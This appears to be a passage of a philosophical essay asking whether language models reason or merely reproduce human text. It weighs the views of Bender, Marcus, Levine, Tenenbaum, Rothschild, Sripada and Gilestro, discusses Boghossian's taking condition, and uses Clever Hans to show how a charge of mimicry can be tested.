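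The argument that language models can only reproduce, and therefore don't reason, fails whether "reproduce" means copying results or copying methods. Copying results isn't reasoning, but models can do more than that, since they can solve problems whose answers appear in no text. Models may well copy many methods, but a system that applies a copied method to new material is doing what the method's inventor did, so copying methods doesn't rule out reasoning.

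### The case for the argument

Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" describes language models as systems that "haphazardly stitch together" text "without any reference to meaning", as quoted in Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap*. The best argument for this view is that we supply the meaning ourselves, out of a habit of assuming that a fluent writer has something in mind. Someone who writes "the bridge is closed" usually knows something about a bridge, and we rely on that when we choose another road. A model might write the same sentence only because such sentences often follow questions about routes.

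That is a good reason not to treat a model's sentences as testimony, but a weaker reason to think the model only stitches text together. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, considers that description reasonable for models like BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) but increasingly wrong for later ones.

The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes a related charge that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made in 2023. He wrote that models "operate over 'fossilized' outputs of human language" and can't understand because they lack generative world models, or internal models of how things behave. This charge is easier to test. Gilestro cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from Llama 2 models that had not been trained on maps. He also cites Karvonen, who recovered the positions of the pieces from a network trained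 only on written chess moves. Recovering a map from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, but Karvonen also found an internal estimate of the players' skill that he could manipulate.

*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), by the Berkeley professor Sergey Levine, begins with a reason to think that language models resemble minds. In science, a simple theory that predicts well is probably right, as Hooke's law is for springs. Language models acquire many of the mind's abilities through a simple training algorithm, so perhaps the mind acquires them through a similar one.

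Levine then suggests that the models may instead get their abilities by copying how human minds work, as revealed in what people write. Training on text would then be a very indirect way of scanning brains, producing a crude copy of human thinking without the learning process behind the original. He thinks this explains why models trained to predict video haven't achieved as much as models trained to predict text, since video shows the physical world but not people's thoughts about it.

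If Levine is right, however, a language model is more like the copied spreadsheet than the photocopy. His account casts doubt on a model's ability to learn new things about the world as people do, but not on its ability to apply the thinking it has copied. On his account, models should do well where people have put their thinking into words and badly where the models must form new concepts from raw experience. GPT-6 Astra's success at unpublished games is some evidence against the second prediction, though those games rely on basic notions that people have described many times.

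Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) prefer to compare language models with inventions like writing and print, which let people use what others have worked out, rather than with individual minds. In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell restates their view that the models are cultural and social technologies, not "intelligent, autonomous agents", and that the important changes are those they bring to human culture and society.

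This explains how a model can be very useful without having any plans of its own. But something that passes on culture may also be able to reason. A textbook and a teacher both pass on what earlier people discovered, but only the teacher can work through a problem that a pupil has just made up. Calling a language model a cultural technology doesn't settle whether it is more like the textbook or the teacher.

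### What language leaves out

In *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that much of what makes thinking possible comes before language. An intelligent animal models the world around it, estimates what its actions would do, and chooses the ones likely to achieve its goals. Mice do this with brains about a thousandth the size of ours, and children do it before they can talk. Language then makes such a mind far more powerful. Tenenbaum calls this route to intelligence "growing up" and contrasts it with "scaling up", in which researchers start with a simple way of learning patterns and hope that everything else will emerge.

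He thinks the difference explains why language models are so uneven. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, got a perfect score on the AIME mathematics competition but less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. An earlier model, o1, did very well on AIME but couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully.

Tenenbaum also cites a study from January 2025 by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, who showed pictures of stacked blocks to models that accept images. The models could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgements about whether a stack would stay up. Researchers had already built a program that matches those judgements closely without being trained on examples of stable and unstable towers. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments with an approximate physics engine, like the ones in video games.

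Tenenbaum's group then combined the two approaches. They described tables of stacked blocks in words, such as one with tall red stacks near the centre and short stacks of mixed colours at the edge. People judged which colour would mostly fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated each description into code for the simulator, and the researchers averaged the results of several translations and runs. The combination predicted people's judgements almost as well as the simulator had when it worked from pictures.

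These results suggest that the models of early 2025 lacked something that a simulator can supply, but they don't support the argument from origin. Tenenbaum acknowledges that scientists wrote at least part of the code for these world models, so his system also gets its physics from people, and more directly than by reading. If human origin disqualified a language model's abilities, it would disqualify his simulator's too. He cares about whether a system builds a model of the situation and draws its conclusions from that model.

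### How much thought language carries

Rothschild agrees that people supplied the concepts, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. Someone who writes "your bicycle has been stolen" has already divided the scene into an owner, a possession and a theft. A language model gets such divisions from its training text, whereas a network trained on video has to learn them without that help.

Rothschild takes the models' success as evidence about language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nobody could learn to reason in a natural language without already having an inner language of thought. Language models appear to be a counterexample, though Rothschild cautions that they show only what is possible. Children may form the concepts of object, cause and agent long before they have words for them, and many researchers think language mainly serves to communicate thoughts we have by other means.

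Rothschild counts a system as reasoning if it regularly draws reasonable conclusions on many subjects without relying on anything close to memorisation. Even this modest standard excludes some fluent systems. He imagines a "fluent idiot" that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies, "Birds build nests in many states." The reply is grammatical and on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. If language models could learn from text only what it sounds like, we would expect them to talk like this, and they generally don't.

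Rothschild and Sergey Levine explain the weakness of video models differently. Levine argues that video doesn't contain human thinking to copy, while Rothschild argues that it contains too much detail to make prediction practical. Yann LeCun worked on video because he believed that success there would lead to success everywhere, but he says in an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text. Both explanations predict this. To test them against each other, researchers could train a model on short, abstract descriptions that a program writes of a simulated world. Such text would be compact, as Rothschild's explanation requires, but it wouldn't record any human thinking.

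Rothschild also says what would prove him wrong, which makes his claim more useful than most in this debate. His examples include a system without language training that could continue videos in ways that require strong causal reasoning, or one that could learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people do. When he wrote in 2024, no AI system could learn games that quickly. Astra has since done so with small games, but it is a language model, so its success is consistent with his claim.

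### Learning from other people

The usual reply to the argument from origin is that people also learn to reason from others. Schoolchildren don't invent long division, and few adults could have come up with algebra. Rothschild mentions research suggesting that people need a system of counting words or symbols even to grasp exact quantities above three. We still credit people with these abilities, so an ability learned from other people's words can belong to the learner.

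People and language models may have more in common than the fact that both learn. In the 2026 podcast interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll), Sripada, a philosopher, lists effects that psychologists first found in people and that also occur in language models. One occurs with sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers expect to end at "barn", so they have to start again when they reach "fell". (It means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.) Another is that both people and models tend to recall the first and last items in a list of words better than the middle ones.

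Sripada's explanation is that prediction is a very powerful way to learn, so two systems that learn by predicting will often arrive at similar ways of thinking. On this view, the models have rediscovered some human methods, not just copied them. But copying is hard to rule out because the models learned from human text. For instance, people rarely write sentences with several clauses nested inside one another because they find them difficult. A model might have trouble with these sentences only because it has seen few of them.

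A language model learns very differently from a pupil in at least three ways, the first of which is the amount of text. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 70 years would take in about 770 million words. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 13,000 times as much, at one and a half tokens per word. A pupil who solves an unusual problem has probably not seen one very like it, whereas a model may have seen hundreds. A correct answer from the model is therefore weaker evidence of a general method than the same answer from a pupil.

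People and models also differ in their experience of the world. A child who reads that a stove is hot has already touched warm things and pulled a hand away. A model trained only on text depends on what people wrote down, and people seldom describe what everyone can see. One would expect such a model to have trouble with stacks of blocks, though developers now train many models on images as well.

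Pupils and models also differ in their goals. A pupil may want to know whether a bridge will hold because she is about to cross it, and she'll notice if the textbook was wrong. Pretraining gives a model no such stake in the answer. Reward training at least makes success and failure have consequences for the model, and a model connected to tools can try things and see the results, but people usually choose the task.

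People also learn from others, so an ability can be one's own even if it was learned from someone else. But a model's ability may still be narrower or less dependable than that of a person with the same test score. The differences in how they learned give us specific reasons to suspect this, and we can test each one.

### When is a charge of mimicry fair?

Gilestro thinks that many critics of language models have stopped responding to evidence. They concede that a model performed well but dismiss any such performance as imitation, because they had already decided that such a system couldn't be intelligent. He calls this the "mimicry trap" and argues that people have fallen into it before.

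Gilestro's most disturbing example is the poet Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Printers there refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet." Even her education counted against her, as a sign that she had merely absorbed what she read. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the arguments, not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything that happens to software.

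To avoid the trap, he says, critics should commit in advance to a result that would change their minds. It should come from a test that someone could run, and they should accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal. This demand is reasonable, and a view like Kambhampati's can meet it, because a model that relies on retrieval should fail when researchers rename the objects in a puzzle.

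Consistency requires the same standard of evidence for everyone, but that doesn't mean everyone must take the same test. If a pupil has seen the answer key, a teacher can fairly set her a new exam without setting one for the whole class. In a study by Loru and colleagues, which Gilestro discusses, six language models rated the credibility of news sources. They agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 percent of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. The researchers nevertheless called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge. Gilestro sees a double standard here, and the label does seem unfair as a general verdict. But the models' training text may have contained the ratings or other discussion of the same outlets, in which case the models might have been repeating a source's reputation instead of judging its reliability. Testing the models on newly founded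 outlets would help settle this.

Gilestro also objects to the inference that a system trained to predict the next token must be doing something too simple to count as reasoning. *Against LLM Reductionism* makes the same point. The training task shapes what a model produces, but we can't infer from it how the model works or what it may have had to develop to predict well. Similarly, natural selection favoured brains that helped animals leave offspring, and this process produced human brains that can also do geometry.

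### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

A philosopher might accept all this and still think reasoning requires more. The most demanding of the three grades of reasoning rests on a condition Boghossian stated in 2014. To infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

The condition can lead to an infinite regress if "taking" means believing. Suppose a woman believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. Before she can infer that the streets are wet, she needs a third belief, that these two premises support the conclusion. If she uses that belief as another premise, she needs a fourth belief, that the three premises support the conclusion. The fourth belief requires a fifth, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion.

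Some philosophers try to stop this regress by treating the taking as part of believing the premises, not as a further belief. Wright (2012) would drop the taking condition altogether, comparing inference with rational action. When someone picks up an umbrella because it's raining, the rain is her reason, and she needn't first judge that rain is a reason to carry one. An inference could rest on reasons in the same way. Smithies adds that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we have gained by inference.

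A shopkeeper who sees prices of 7 and 8 and immediately thinks "15" is a hard case for the condition. Boghossian calls such quick, effortless thinking "inference 1.5" and accepts that it seems to involve no state of taking, though an adult could form the relevant thought. The shopkeeper doesn't meet the condition on a strict reading, but on a more generous one it's enough that she would point to the two prices if a customer asked about the total, and would correct the total if the 8 turned out to be a 3.

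A language model can cite premises for its answer, but that may not be enough to show that it reasoned from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but its circuit had computed the sum another way. Even if this counts as treating the carried 1 as support for the answer, the model did not give the answer because of it. Working that a model writes out before answering is more promising evidence of reasoning, provided that altering the working changes the answer. People also misdescribe how they reached a conclusion, so a single mismatch between explanation and process can't show that a system never reasons.

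Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require less. In their view, a thinker implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion if a rule built into its cognitive architecture guides it from one sentence-like representation to the next. The mechanism that Yang and colleagues found in Llama 3, which tracks a word's role regardless of which word it is, comes fairly close to this, though it is debatable whether a rule learned in training is "built in". The crude rules of thumb that models use for subtraction are less likely to qualify, because no single rule leads from the two numbers to the result. The bumblebees in the ball experiment can't tell us what they take to support a conclusion, and nobody knows whether they have any sentence-like representations.

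None of these versions depends on where the thinker got the rule. Someone who learned a form of argument from a logic textbook can meet even the strict condition, so the most demanding account of reasoning does not support the argument from origin.

A model's history may matter more to what its words mean. On some theories, a word stands for a thing only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection to it, and a model trained on text has never seen or touched anything. Gilestro considers this a serious objection that current evidence doesn't settle. But people can talk about Aristotle without having met him, because the name reached them through a long chain of speakers and writers. A model's training text is part of many such chains, and philosophers disagree about whether learning from text is enough to join one. If it isn't, "Dallas" in a model's answer might not refer to Dallas.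 The model could still draw its conclusions correctly, as a pupil can solve an equation for *x* without knowing what *x* stands for.

### What Clever Hans had learned

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and apparently believed the horse could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually answered wrongly when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Pfungst also found that questioners tensed slightly while they waited and then, without realising it, moved their heads when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement.

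Hans had a real and rather subtle ability to read his questioner, which people mistook for arithmetic. He had been rewarded in training for stopping at the right tap in front of a man who knew the answer, so watching the man worked as well as adding. This history didn't prove that Hans was watching, but it suggested an alternative explanation that Pfungst could test. If Hans had still answered correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer, his training would have been no reason to doubt that he could add.

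A charge of mimicry can be scientific when observation can test it. Gilestro argues that the charge must identify a property that real intelligence has and the imitation lacks, and he worries that critics choose one that nobody could observe. In the case of Hans, the missing property was easy to observe, because a horse that could add would have kept adding when the questioner left.

We can likewise ask what other strategies would have succeeded in a language model's training. If the test questions were online, remembering them would have worked as well as solving them. If nearly every number in a school exercise matters, using all of them would have worked as well as judging which are relevant. That may be why some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

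Knowing how a model receives text can also help predict its failures. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Carroll, a physicist, says he took this as very good evidence that they don't think as people do. Sripada replies that a model receives text as tokens and seldom deals with single letters. Someone who knew this could have predicted that a model might explain general relativity and still miscount letters. The mistake mostly reflects the form of the model's input, so it is weak evidence about whether the model can reason.

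Gilestro uses a thought experiment to examine how much weight origin should carry once there is other evidence. He imagines finding a language model in an extraterrestrial probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings as one from a Californian company, but no record of how it came about. He suspects many people would think the model from the probe more likely to be intelligent. He accepts that this isn't obviously inconsistent, since a system's history is evidence about what kind of system it is.

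Some invented figures show how quickly such a difference can shrink. Suppose one person knows that the model learned from most of the web and gives it a 20 percent chance of having a general method for some kind of problem. Another finds it in the probe and says 60 percent. The model then takes a test that a general method would pass 90 percent of the time and memory would pass only 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, their estimates should rise to 69 and 93 percent. If it also passes a second, independent test, they should rise to 95 and 99 percent.

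The tests must be ones that the suspected shortcut would probably fail. A hundred more correct answers in front of von Osten would have been almost no further evidence that the horse could add, because a horse that only watched his face would have given the same answers.
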